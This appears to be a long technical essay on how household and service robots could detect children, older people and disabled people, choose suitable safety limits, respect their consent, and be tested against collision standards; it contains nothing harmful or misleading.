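Robots have been able to sort people by mobility aid since at least 2017. *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) describes using a depth camera to distinguish people with crutches, walkers and wheelchairs from other pedestrians. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) compares seven detectors on video from a car park in Montreal. The table gives the highest average precision that any of the seven achieved for each group. Average precision runs from 0 to 100%, and both missed people and false detections lower it.

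| Person in the video | Best average precision |
|---|---|
| Someone pushing a person in a wheelchair | 98.3% |
| Wheelchair user alone | 88.9% |
| Walker user, resting | 79.5% |
| Walker user, walking | 71.6% |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 66.2% |
| Cane user | 26.5% |

A cane is thin, and the detectors often took its user for a pedestrian without an aid. This error is serious because someone who depends on a cane may fall after a light push. The videos also showed graduate students acting as aid users. They probably held and moved the aids differently from everyday users, so the scores for real users could well be lower.

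### What a voice reveals

Young children tend to talk to devices instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Stewart, Kraus and colleagues gave recordings of 278 American children, all under 13, to language models that accept audio, and asked whether the speaker was over 13. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the recordings. Both extremes came from the same OpenAI model, which had its lowest error rate with clips of about 30 seconds and its highest with clips of six seconds. Most commands to a robot are shorter than six seconds.

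Many voice products first turn speech into text, which discards the sound of the voice. When the models received perfect transcripts of the 30-second clips, two of the three classified more than half of the children as over 13. Real transcripts would contain errors. Speech recognition is generally less accurate for young children than for adults, and it is also less accurate for people whose speech is slurred by a stroke or cerebral palsy. These errors are dangerous if they prevent a robot from recognising the word "stop".

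The error rate also depends on how researchers treat refusals, so a manufacturer could quote very different figures for the same model. For the six-second clips, the OpenAI model was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave. Counting every missing answer as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7%, and counting every one as "adult" raises it to 80.1%.

Some failures came from a faulty software library rather than the children's voices. The library encoded one set of recordings twice, so Google's Gemini model received unreadable data. Gemini still gave ages for 70 of the 84 clips and described the voices as those of mature adults. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4. No error message appeared, and the researchers spent months looking for other explanations.

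### Clues in conversation and habits

A text chat offers only indirect clues to a user's age, such as mentions of homework, a bedtime or a landlord. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such clues in Chinese conversations and has to quote the words it relies on. The system must also work out whom each clue describes, since "my exam is tomorrow" and "my son's exam is tomorrow" suggest very different ages for the user.

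The system identified 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it labelled as minors were minors. However, the test conversations were synthetic. The task is also hard for people. Fifty adult readers were right 73% of the time on a selection with many difficult conversations, and 55% of the time on borderline ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as general topics of conversation, the time of day they use it and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly put in teen mode. An age estimate for each account would be little use to a household robot, because a whole family may share one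 account.

A robot that lives with people can sometimes learn their needs by watching them. If a man never reacts to a warning tone but turns when a light flashes, he probably cannot hear the tone, and the robot can use the light without knowing his diagnosis. Someone who starts to walk more slowly or reach for the furniture may have poor balance. This evidence takes days or weeks to collect, so it cannot protect a visitor. It can also mislead, because some people just ignore robots.

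### A detector that catches 95% of children

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if children are rare. Suppose that 2% of the people a hotel robot meets are children. Its detector recognises 95% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of adults. In 10,000 encounters, the robot meets 200 children and 9,800 adults. The detector catches 190 of the children and raises 490 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

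$$P(\text{child} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{190}{680} \approx 28\%$$

The detector misses ten children in 10,000 encounters, so a robot that meets 500 people a day would miss a child about every other day. The detector raises no alarm in 9,320 of those encounters, ten of which are with children. When it raises no alarm, the chance that the person is a child therefore falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how badly the robot could hurt a child it mistook for an adult.

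The same detector gives very different results in other places. The shares of children in a home and a nursery below are assumptions.

| Setting | Share of children | Alarms that are real | Missed children per 1,000 encounters | Chance of a child when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 2% | 28% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Family home | 25% | 86% | 12.5 | 1.7% |
| Nursery | 80% | 99% | 40 | 17% |

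In a nursery, the setting is a better source of information than the detector. A robot that assumed everyone there was a child would not miss any children, so the detector adds almost nothing.

The same calculation helps interpret Zhang and colleagues' 94%. Half of their test conversations came from minors, and the system labelled about 6% of the adults as minors. If only 2% of the conversations had come from minors, about 23% of the people it labelled as minors would actually have been minors.

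A robot usually observes the same person many times, which helps only if its errors vary between observations. In one of Stewart and colleagues' tests, Gemini judged the age of each of 28 children 27 times, under different background noises. It placed 68% of them over 13 at least once but none of them most of the time, so a majority vote would have corrected every error. Repeating the judgment does not help much when the recording is too short. On the six-second clips from another collection, a majority vote still misjudged 12 to 38% of the children, depending on the model.

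### Should robots label people by age?

The team that ran the child crash tests recommends that automated vehicles label people by age or gender, within data-privacy rules, to recognise those who are vulnerable. In the team's simulations, limiting speed near vulnerable people was the most effective way to reduce injuries. Labels would let a robot slow down only where necessary.

This argument is strongest for small children, because nearly all of them need a slower robot. It is weaker for older people, who differ far more from one another, and weaker still for gender, since slowing the robot for every woman would restrict many who are sturdier than the average man.

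The most obvious objection is privacy. A camera that looks for children's faces has to analyse everyone's, including those of bystanders who never agreed to it. Correcting a mistake can require even more personal data. Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI has called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

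In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), several people with mobility disabilities said they would be reassured if a pavement robot showed that it had recognised their disability and could adapt to their mobility aid. But participants also doubted whether robots could recognise the wide range of aids and the different ways people use them. Visible reactions can also compromise privacy. If a robot swings wide around one person in a queue, it reveals something about that person to everyone else there. A stored disability label could also reach an employer or insurer.

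Labels also invite stereotypes, such as the pity that language models assigned to blind people in the robot experiments described earlier. Recognition errors affect some groups more than others. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average in how often detectors missed men and women, but on one set of night-time images, seven of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Accuracy can also vary by region. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reports that NIST's results include separate error figures for different parts of the world.

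Labelling seems justified for small children if the robot uses the label at once and does not store it. Asking older and disabled people is usually more accurate and more respectful than labelling them.

### Age checks and data protection in law

Most laws on age assurance, which means checking or estimating age, concern online services, and Stewart and colleagues summarise the main ones. The American children's privacy law, COPPA, protects users under 13, while the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's design code for children add safeguards for everyone under 18. The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for content restricted to adults. California's 2022 design code, which has faced long court challenges, lets businesses either estimate users' ages or apply child-level protection to everyone. None of these laws sets an acceptable error rate.

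ISO/IEC 27566-1, an early technical standard published in 2025, provides a framework for age-assurance systems that includes privacy and security. It covers decisions about who may access something, not how fast a robot should move.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. Estimating a stranger's height or age without identifying them generally falls outside the biometric category, but can still count as processing personal data. A stored note that a named resident is unsteady is health data. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect only the data they need for their purpose. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban does not list age or disability.

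### Measuring height and movement instead

Several constraints require only measurements, so the robot doesn't have to classify the person. To keep its arm away from faces, a robot needs the position of each head, which a depth camera can measure directly whether the person is a four-year-old or a man in a wheelchair. The robot can also measure how fast someone is approaching, how far a walking frame extends, and whether there is a wall behind the person. If it misclassifies a kneeling adult as a child, it only slows down for a moment.

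Simpler sensors also collect less personal information. *DROW* (2016) describes software that detects wheelchairs and walkers with a laser scanner alone, although it often confuses the two. Faces are hard to make out in the heat images that Ni and colleagues used. This protects privacy well at a busy junction, but a silhouette is enough to identify each member of a family of four.

Walking speed can indicate poor balance, and a robot can measure it over a few metres. A full recording of someone's gait can identify them, so the robot should keep the speed and delete the recording.

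No such measurement will reveal fragile bones or numb feet, so someone has to tell the robot about them. The robot can store the constraint without the diagnosis. The setting "No sustained pressure on the feet" protects a woman with nerve damage as well as an entry in her medical history would, and it reveals much less to a visitor who reads the settings.

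## How a system changes its behaviour once it knows

A setting such as "No sustained pressure on the feet" protects a woman with nerve damage only if the robot follows it during every task, including tasks nobody anticipated when the setting was entered. The robot has to estimate who is within reach, choose a constraint profile that suits them, and enforce it in a software layer that its task planner cannot override.

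The task planner decides what the robot does next. In many newer robots it is a learned model whose mistakes are hard to predict. The enforcing layer, which engineers call a safety filter or shield, checks each movement the planner proposes. It allows movements that meet the constraints and changes the others or replaces them with safe ones. If the planner could switch the constraints off, a single bad plan would remove the protection.

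Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose keeping some protections, such as emergency braking, always on and activating others when a task needs them. They leave the rules for settling conflicts between protections to future work, but those rules matter a great deal in a home with several people.

### A shield that checks every movement

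*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes SARA shield, which checks a robot's planned movement about 167 times a second. Each time, it calculates everywhere the robot could be during the next small step followed by a complete braking manoeuvre, and everywhere each part of a person's body could be if it moved at up to 1.6 m/s. The robot takes the step if the two regions don't overlap, or if it would be slow enough wherever they do. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. If the robot starts from a standstill, it therefore always has a way to stop that has passed the check.

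How slowly the robot must move depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the person could be trapped. The shield limits kinetic energy, measured in joules (J). The table lists some of these limits.

| Body part | Blunt part of the robot | Sharp edge, person trapped | Sharp edge, person free to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
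| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |

For the 10 kg arm in the earlier examples, 1.6 J corresponds to 0.57 m/s and 0.02 J to 0.06 m/s. The blunt limits are pain limits from ISO's figures for adults, while most of the sharp ones are injury limits from laboratory tests of skin damage. Oddly, this means the shield allows 2 J when a wedge-shaped tool hits a hand that is free to recoil, four times the energy it allows for a blunt surface.

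To measure how much this protection slows a robot, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated a robot working beside them. With SARA shield, the robot covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered with no protection. A robot that never exceeded 0.25 m/s covered 38.5%, and one that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8%. When the shield treated every contact as if the person were trapped, the robot covered 82.3%. Most of the gain over the two simpler methods therefore came from tracking where people were and working out how fast the robot could safely touch them.

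That tracking used a motion-capture system, which few homes will have. The shield also needs a map of the surfaces against which someone could be trapped, and it assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s or runs into the robot, though a four-year-old may do both. The shield's limits vary by body part but not by person, so an 82-year-old woman with osteoporosis has the same 1.6 J limit at the chest as a builder. This is fairly easy to change, because the table of limits can be replaced without altering the method of checking. For children, the assumed speed would have to change too.

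### What to leave to a language model

In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of constraint for a robot that feeds, washes and cooks for people. Engineers set the hard constraints in advance, such as keeping 10 cm away from people while cutting with a knife. A language model adds soft constraints to suit the situation, such as not blocking the user's view of the television. The filter must satisfy every hard constraint but can relax a soft one at a penalty.

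For a minimum distance, the filter works with the spare distance $h = d - d_{\min}$, where $d$ is the present gap and $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted one. It requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so the robot may approach only at a speed proportional to the distance it has to spare. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the minimum is 10 cm, the robot may approach at 1 m/s from 60 cm away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 15 cm.

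The filter takes about 0.15 milliseconds per correction, while the language model takes about two seconds to write its constraints, once per skill. A child running at 3 m/s covers six metres in those two seconds. The model also missed 5 to 11% of the constraints that human annotators considered necessary, even when given a perfect description of the scene. It is therefore a reasonable way to add courtesy, but a poor way to protect someone who has just walked in. In one of the paper's examples, a speed cap during feeding is a soft constraint, but it should be a hard constraint for a person with brittle bones.

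### Fixed limits, a few profiles or a limit for each person

The simplest policy is to apply one strict set of limits to everybody. It needs no cameras and can't fail because of a missed detection. But *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that a robot has to assume the worst case if it can't detect where people's bodies are. In a home, that means keeping to the 0.08 m/s calculated earlier for a child's face. Strict force limits also rule out some tasks. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* caps contact at 35 N on the arm and 21 N on the abdomen, which is workable for washing a person but not for lifting one.

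A few discrete profiles restrict fewer people, and a manufacturer can test each one thoroughly. *ARGOS* (2026), which uses a language model to derive safety requirements for robots, defines such profiles. A toddler is 70 to 95 cm tall and has fingers that fit into 5 mm gaps. A child is 80 to 120 cm tall and can dart sideways within 0.3 seconds. An elderly person is anyone aged 65 or over, with slower reactions and poorer balance. These definitions work poorly for people near the boundaries. A child of 125 cm fits neither of the first two, and the third assigns slower reactions and poorer balance to a fit cyclist as soon as she turns 65.

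Some evidence suggests that a few profiles could cover how safe people feel, though not how much force their ribs can take. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, gave each participant in a simulated rescue a personal parameter for perceived safety, and found that responses clustered into a small number of user types. But participants who played the casualty felt less safe with repeated exposure, so a type assigned on the first day may not stay accurate.

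Limits for each individual should in principle fit best. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate a starting limit for each body part $b$ as

$$f_{\max}(b) = 0.7 \times f_{\text{pain}}(b) \times S$$

where $f_{\text{pain}}$ is the Magdeburg pain limit. $S$ comes from a survey of 98 people, many of them with disabilities, about where they would accept a robot's touch. It is 1 for the region they chose most often and lower for the others. If people chose the forearm half as often as the most popular region, its limit would be 0.7 × 100 × 0.5, or 35 N.

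The robot then adjusts the force limit to what the person says. If someone says "My stomach hurts a bit", it lowers the limit slightly at the abdomen. The robot withdraws its arm, uses a simulation to find a way to reduce that force without pressing too hard elsewhere, and then resumes. Seven of eight volunteers preferred this to a simpler method, though none had visible mobility limitations.

The formula is only partly personal. $S$ measures where people in general are willing to be touched, so a person's osteoporosis does not lower it. Spoken feedback can also raise a limit, which is dangerous for someone who cannot feel the contact. A sensible version would let feedback lower a limit freely but raise it only to a ceiling based on the person's bones, skin and sensation.

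Full personalisation also multiplies the settings to test. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with a filter that accepts a new constraint as a photograph of the situation to avoid, without retraining. It performs about as well as a filter trained for that constraint alone. However, the tests used a simulated car and a robot arm sweeping objects off a table, not people. For now, the best compromise is probably a few thoroughly tested profiles, with personal adjustments inside fixed bounds.

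### When the estimate is uncertain

A robot is rarely certain which profile applies. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a filter that keeps several hypotheses about a person and guards against every action possible under any of them. It drops a hypothesis only when its probability falls below a set threshold. In a simulation, a car had to work out whether someone crossing the road was a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider, while the person moved in ways meant to confuse it. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and finished its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored what the car had learned about the person, it stayed safe in 77.7% and finished in 37.6%.

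Learning about the person made the system both safer and more useful, but most of the remaining failures came from wrong inferences. In a further 20,000 trials, 71% of those in which the system inferred wrongly ended unsafely, compared with 0.5% of the others. Hu therefore adds a check on whether the inference can be trusted. If it can't, the system hands over control or switches to a stricter filter.

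The example uses a threshold of 20%. A home robot with that setting would stop protecting a child if it calculated a 19% chance that one was present.

The safety margin that Pagliarani and colleagues propose, $\rho = 1 - F/F_{\max}$, has a similar weakness if the robot doesn't know whose $F_{\max}$ to use. The robot goes ahead only if a cautious estimate of the margin is positive. The true margin should fall below this estimate in at most a small share $\alpha$ of trials. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, and steadying someone's arm takes more than 60 N in only 5% of trials. With a limit of 80 N, the estimate is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25, and the robot goes ahead. With a limit of 50 N for a frail person, the estimate is −0.2, and the robot uses its fallback.

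If 2% of the people the robot meets are frail and it cannot tell which, they all fit within the 5% of trials that the estimate ignores. The estimated margin can then stay positive even if the robot would exceed the limit for every frail person it helped. The robot should therefore choose the profile by weighing the harm to the vulnerable person before it calculates the margin.

### When slowing down is worth it

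Let $p$ be the probability that the person is vulnerable, $C$ the cost of slowing down and $H$ the harm that slowing avoids if they are. The robot pays $C$ whoever is there, so the strict profile is worth using when

$$pH > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm avoided by slowing is 200 times as bad as the delay. The threshold is then 1/200, or 0.5%. The harm avoided, $H$, is an average over encounters, most of which would end without a collision at any speed. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury 200,000 times as bad as a short delay gives this ratio.

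In the hotel from the earlier example, 2% of people are children, so the robot should be strict by default. When the detector raises no alarm, the probability that a person is a child falls to about 0.1%, and the robot may move at normal speed. In the family home, where a quarter of encounters are with children, the probability falls only to 1.7%, so the robot should stay strict.

The table shows the total penalty for each of three policies over 10,000 encounters, with 1 point for each slowdown and 200 points for each child met at normal speed.

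| Setting | Always strict | Always normal | Normal when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, 2% children | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2,680 |
| Family home, 25% children | 10,000 | 500,000 | 27,750 |
| Nursery, 80% children | 10,000 | 1,600,000 | 87,700 |

Relying on the detector cuts the cost by almost three quarters in the hotel but nearly triples it in the home. To justify normal speed in the home, the detector would have to recognise about 98.6% of children instead of 95%. A second look would also be enough, but only if its errors were independent of the first look's, which they are not when a child is behind a sofa and hidden both times.

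The rule adds up the burdens of delay and injury without accounting for who bears them, although the person who waits for the slow robot may be disabled and the person it protects may be a passing visitor. It treats slowing down as always safer, which is wrong for someone halfway out of bed. It also treats each encounter separately, so a busy robot can satisfy the rule every time and still injure an unacceptable number of children in a year. A manufacturer would also need a limit on total injuries.

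The system also usually has more options than just two speeds. A wider route round a person adds a few seconds and may remove most of the risk. $H$ depends on the task too. An arm carrying a kettle can do far more damage than one carrying a pillow, so its threshold should be lower.

### One household, one afternoon

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with osteoporosis lives with her husband, who has a spinal cord injury and uses a wheelchair. Their robot has two padded arms and can lift him onto the bed. Their four-year-old grandson comes to visit at three o'clock.

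The robot has stored settings for the couple but none for the boy. It should tighten its limits as soon as it sees someone a metre tall, without waiting to be sure. When all three people are within reach, it uses the strictest value for each constraint separately. The values below are illustrative, and the speeds come from the earlier examples with a 10 kg arm.

| Constraint | Woman | Boy | Man | All three in reach |
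|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest arm speed close to the body | 0.25 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Approach speed to allow for | 1.6 m/s | 3 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Smallest gap when stopping in their path | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Hot drinks | Hand over directly | Keep out of reach | Use a lid | Lidded, handed to an adult |

The combined profile matches none of the three people, so copying the profile of whoever seems most vulnerable would not be enough. The boy's profile, for example, would let the robot stop too close in front of the wheelchair. SARA shield follows the same rule on a smaller scale by applying the lowest limit when several body parts, even those of different people, could be trapped together.

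A robot should adjust its limits only for people who could reach it before it stops. If a boy is asleep upstairs behind a closed door, a robot in the kitchen doesn't need to apply the limits set for him.

At half past three, the man wants to lie down, so the robot has to lift him. He weighs 60 kg, which means supporting about 590 N. The robot has to hold him firmly so that he doesn't slip, and move quickly because hanging in the air sets off his spasms. The lift would be impossible if the strictest force limit applied to every contact, so limits should be set for each contact with each person. The padded arms may carry the man's full weight, while every other surface stays within the limits for his wife and the boy.

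An adjustable force limit needs a wide enough range. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot whose force cap can be set from 5 to 15 N, low for a hug and higher for helping someone to stand. Even 15 N at each of the six points it controls on its arms and shoulders adds up to only 90 N, less than a sixth of the man's weight. There is also no separate layer that enforces the cap. The controller takes it as an input and has learned to stay within it.

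The conflict over speed is harder to resolve. Raising the man half a metre at 0.1 m/s takes five seconds, in which a running child can cover 15 metres, and hardly any home has that much clear floor. Slowing the lift would leave the man hanging for longer and give the boy more time to get underneath. The robot should ask the grandmother to take the boy into another room and shut the door before it starts lifting. If the boy gets in anyway, the robot should bring the man to the nearest safe support, because stopping would leave him in the air.

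At half past four, the robot loses sight of the boy. It should relax its limits much more slowly than it tightened them. Suppose that he is equally likely to have left or to be behind the furniture, and that a hidden child comes back into view after 20 seconds on average, at random. After $t$ seconds without a sighting, the probability that he is still there is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{-t/20}}{1 + e^{-t/20}}$$

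This falls below the 0.5% threshold after about 106 seconds. But a child who has fallen asleep behind the sofa would not reappear in that time, so seeing him leave is much better evidence that he has gone than not seeing him.

If someone hangs a coat over the camera, the robot can no longer see the people in the room, but they are still there. It should therefore return to the default profile and keep any stricter limits for those it last saw. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a more gradual response, in which a filter widens its safety margin as predictions about people become less certain. If the camera fails while the robot is lifting someone, the robot can still use the force and position sensors in its arms to lower them.

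The robot should use the same estimate to decide what to say. If it slows its arm for a four-year-old, it should not tell him the adult dose of paracetamol. However, motion limits depend on who could touch the robot, while speech limits depend on who asked and who can hear. If the woman asks for her tablets while the boy is in the room, the robot can answer her normally but should put the packet into her hand, not on the table.

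The robot should also have a higher confidence threshold for changing its answers than for slowing its arm. If it mistakes the woman for a child, slowing the arm delays her by a few seconds, but giving her an answer meant for a child leaves her without information about her own medicine. When the robot is unsure who spoke, it can ask.

### Who may relax a limit

After a week of slow lifts, the man tells the robot to go faster. It is his body, and he knows better than any manufacturer how a slow lift feels. People who can walk take risks every day with ladders, knives and hot pans, without having to ask permission. In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske called this freedom "the dignity of risk" and argued that overprotection denies it to people with intellectual disabilities.

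The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives this argument legal weight. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide them with any support they need to exercise it. This is the basis of supported decision-making, in which someone helps a person to understand and express a choice but does not make it for them. The committee that monitors the Convention wrote in 2014 that if a person's wishes remain unclear after real efforts to find out, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their "best interests".

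There are also serious reasons to refuse the man's request. He can feel a lift above his injury, but below it he may not notice the robot damaging his skin. A carer in a hurry might press him to agree. Article 12 itself calls for safeguards against undue influence, and Article 16 requires states to protect disabled people from exploitation, violence and abuse. The manufacturer also has reason to be cautious, because EU law does not let it contract out of liability for injuries caused by a defective product.

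Governments disagree about how far the Convention goes. When Australia ratified it, the government declared that others may still decide for a person as a last resort. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows decisions in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity. But it requires others to give the person all practicable help to decide first, and an unwise choice alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity.

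The man can make this choice, so the robot should respect it within the range of speeds that its maker has tested. He also needs to understand what he is agreeing to. When Madan and colleagues compared ways of giving feedback about contact, 10 of the 11 participants preferred to describe how it felt rather than give a force in newtons. Asking the man to accept "a 20% higher force limit" would therefore be a poor way to get his consent. The robot could demonstrate a slightly faster lift with a therapist present, explain that he may not feel a sore developing, and have someone check his skin afterwards.

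His consent covers only himself. He cannot accept a risk for his grandson, and his wife cannot waive the limits that protect a visiting nurse. The table lists proposals for who could relax each kind of limit.

| Limit | Who may relax it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and firmness of help with a person's own body | That person, with support if they want it | Within the tested range, and easy to reverse |
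| Protection of an adult bystander | That bystander | Only for themselves |
| Protection of a child | Nobody while the child is in reach | An adult can take the child elsewhere |
| Braking, sensor checks and support during a lift | Nobody in the home | Changes need new tests by the manufacturer |

The robot should slow down or begin a safe stop when anyone asks, including the boy or a voice on the television. A request to speed up needs better evidence that it came from the right person, such as a button press on the man's own wheelchair.

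A relative's request for stricter limits also needs scrutiny. If the couple's daughter tells the robot never to give her mother a kitchen knife, the mother loses the ability to cook and may never learn why the robot keeps refusing. She should be able to see the setting and cancel it. *Safety with Agency*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted motor racing, describes a filter that changes a driver's actions as little as possible. In the kitchen, the robot might similarly hand her the knife handle-first and offer to chop the pumpkin.

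If the mother develops dementia, her capacity to decide may vary from one decision to the next. On a given morning she may be able to choose between tea and coffee but not judge whether she has already taken her tablets. A robot cannot assess her capacity reliably, and it should not infer it from a diagnosis in its settings. It can follow her wishes when a mistake would do little harm, such as when she asks for a second cup of tea. With the tablets, it should call someone she has chosen to help her decide, and stay with her until they answer.

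## How to test that the adjustment works

A manufacturer who says that a home robot "adapts safely" to a four-year-old is making five claims. The limits in the child's constraint profile must be low enough for a child. The robot must recognise him, switch to his profile before he comes within reach, and keep to it. Everyone in the room must still get the help they need. Any of these can fail on its own. If each worked 95% of the time and the failures were unrelated, all five would work together only 77% of the time.

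The table gives a test for each claim. The pass criteria are illustrations.

| Claim | Test | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The limit suits the group | Check it against dummy tests, body models and accident data for that group | Injury risk stays acceptable even at the pessimistic end of the estimate |
| The system recognises the person | Show it people it has never seen, some of them partly hidden | It misses none of about 215 children |
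| The profile switches in time | Move a child dummy out from behind furniture | The robot slows to the child limit before the dummy reaches it, in every run |
| The robot obeys the profile | Measure force, pressure, speed and distance under each profile | No run breaks a limit |
| The person still gets help | Have the intended users do everyday tasks with the profile on | Each group completes the share of tasks that its members set beforehand |

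### Measuring a collision

Engineers have the most experience with testing whether a robot obeys a limit. COVR, an EU-funded project on robots that share space with people, organised its tests around "safety skills". A skill is a robot's ability to reduce one kind of risk by any means, so the same test works for robots with soft covers and robots with fast brakes. Bessler and colleagues counted 19 COVR test protocols in 2021.

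The European standards body CEN then published an agreement based on the project, *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022). It lists six skills: limiting the energy of a collision, keeping a safe distance, not falling over, limiting the range of movement, staying aligned with a person's joints, and limiting the load on a strapped-in limb. Testers have to set the pass criteria before they measure anything. None of the six covers recognising who is present or giving them the help they need.

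The specification ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes how to measure force and pressure in collisions. It applies to professional robots in industry and services and excludes consumer and medical robots, although testers may borrow its methods for them. It does not cover friction, shear or falls, so a home robot could pass every measurement and still drag on someone's skin or knock them over.

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) sets out the procedure. The tester uses an instrument with a force sensor behind a spring, a soft pad on the front and a pressure-sensitive foil on top. The tester chooses a spring whose stiffness matches the body part, such as 25 N/mm for the chest or 75 N/mm for the face, and fixes the instrument to a rigid frame. The robot then runs its final program and hits the instrument three times. It fails if any of the three results exceeds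 the limit.

The protocol requires testers to switch off anything that reduces the force of a collision but is not "safety-rated", meaning built and certified to the reliability that a safety function needs. If an adaptive robot uses an uncertified learned vision model to recognise children and slow down for them, the tester has to measure the collision at the full speed the robot uses around adults.

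### Converting the result for a child

A real chest moves away when a robot hits it, but an instrument on a rigid frame cannot, so it records too much force. The protocol corrects for this by multiplying the measured force by

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_H + m_R}}, \qquad m_R = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{F\,T}{v}$$

Here $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot, $F$ is the peak force on the instrument, $T$ is the time it takes to reach that peak, and $v$ is the robot's speed at impact. The first formula follows from the two-mass model used for the adult speed limits. The second gives the robot's effective mass from the force and time needed to stop it. The force rises roughly like the first quarter of a sine wave, so its average is $2/\pi$ of the peak, and that average multiplied by $T$ equals the robot's momentum, $m_R v$.

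The protocol supplies one set of body masses, with 50 kg for the trunk and no values for children. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg produces a reading of 300 N. With the adult trunk mass, $R$ is 0.9, rounded as the protocol specifies, and the corrected force is 270 N, just within the 280 N limit for a brief blow to an adult chest. With the 8 kg estimated earlier for a small child's chest, $R$ falls to 0.7 and the corrected force to 210 N.

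Entering the child's mass therefore makes the test easier to pass. The robot fails only if the tester also lowers the limit, for example to the illustrative 140 N used in the earlier child calculation. An accurate measurement of 210 N doesn't show whether a child can tolerate that force.

### How much the results vary

Where the tester puts the instrument can change the result. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two common robot arms downwards onto a measuring device and found that the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. The force was greater near the robot's base and at lower heights. A tester who measures only at adult chest height may therefore miss the larger forces at a child's height.

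Results can also vary between repeats in the same set-up. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 contacts at 0.4 m/s produced an average of 98 N, give or take 44 N, against a limit of 140 N. If the 44 N is a standard deviation and the forces follow a bell curve, about 17% of contacts exceeded the limit. A robot like that would still pass three runs in a row 57% of the time. The researchers attribute much of the spread to how squarely the arm hit the device and to the timing of the stop command, and real collisions vary at least as much.

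Pressure is harder to measure than force. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a Korean impact trial in which all the pressure readings were discarded, because the film did not cover the whole contact area and probably reacted too slowly to catch the peak. An earlier report of the same trial, by Han, Lim and colleagues, had found that pain from impacts began at surprisingly low pressures compared with slow pressing, which is the result a film that missed the peaks would produce. A limit based on those early figures would have slowed robots down because of a sensor fault.

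### Distance and switching

CEN's agreement includes an example test of whether a mobile robot keeps a required distance from a person. The robot drives towards a cylinder that represents the leg of a standing person or the torso of someone lying down. The tester measures the gap after the robot stops, and repeats the test at least three times for each combination of speed, load and floor. The pass rule is printed backwards, so a robot passes if its largest gap does not exceed the required minimum. The rule is clearly meant to require that the smallest gap be at least the minimum, because the smallest gap is what the tester records on the report form.

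The cylinder never moves. A note suggests allowing for a worker walking at the usual 1.6 m/s, which is too slow to cover a running child.

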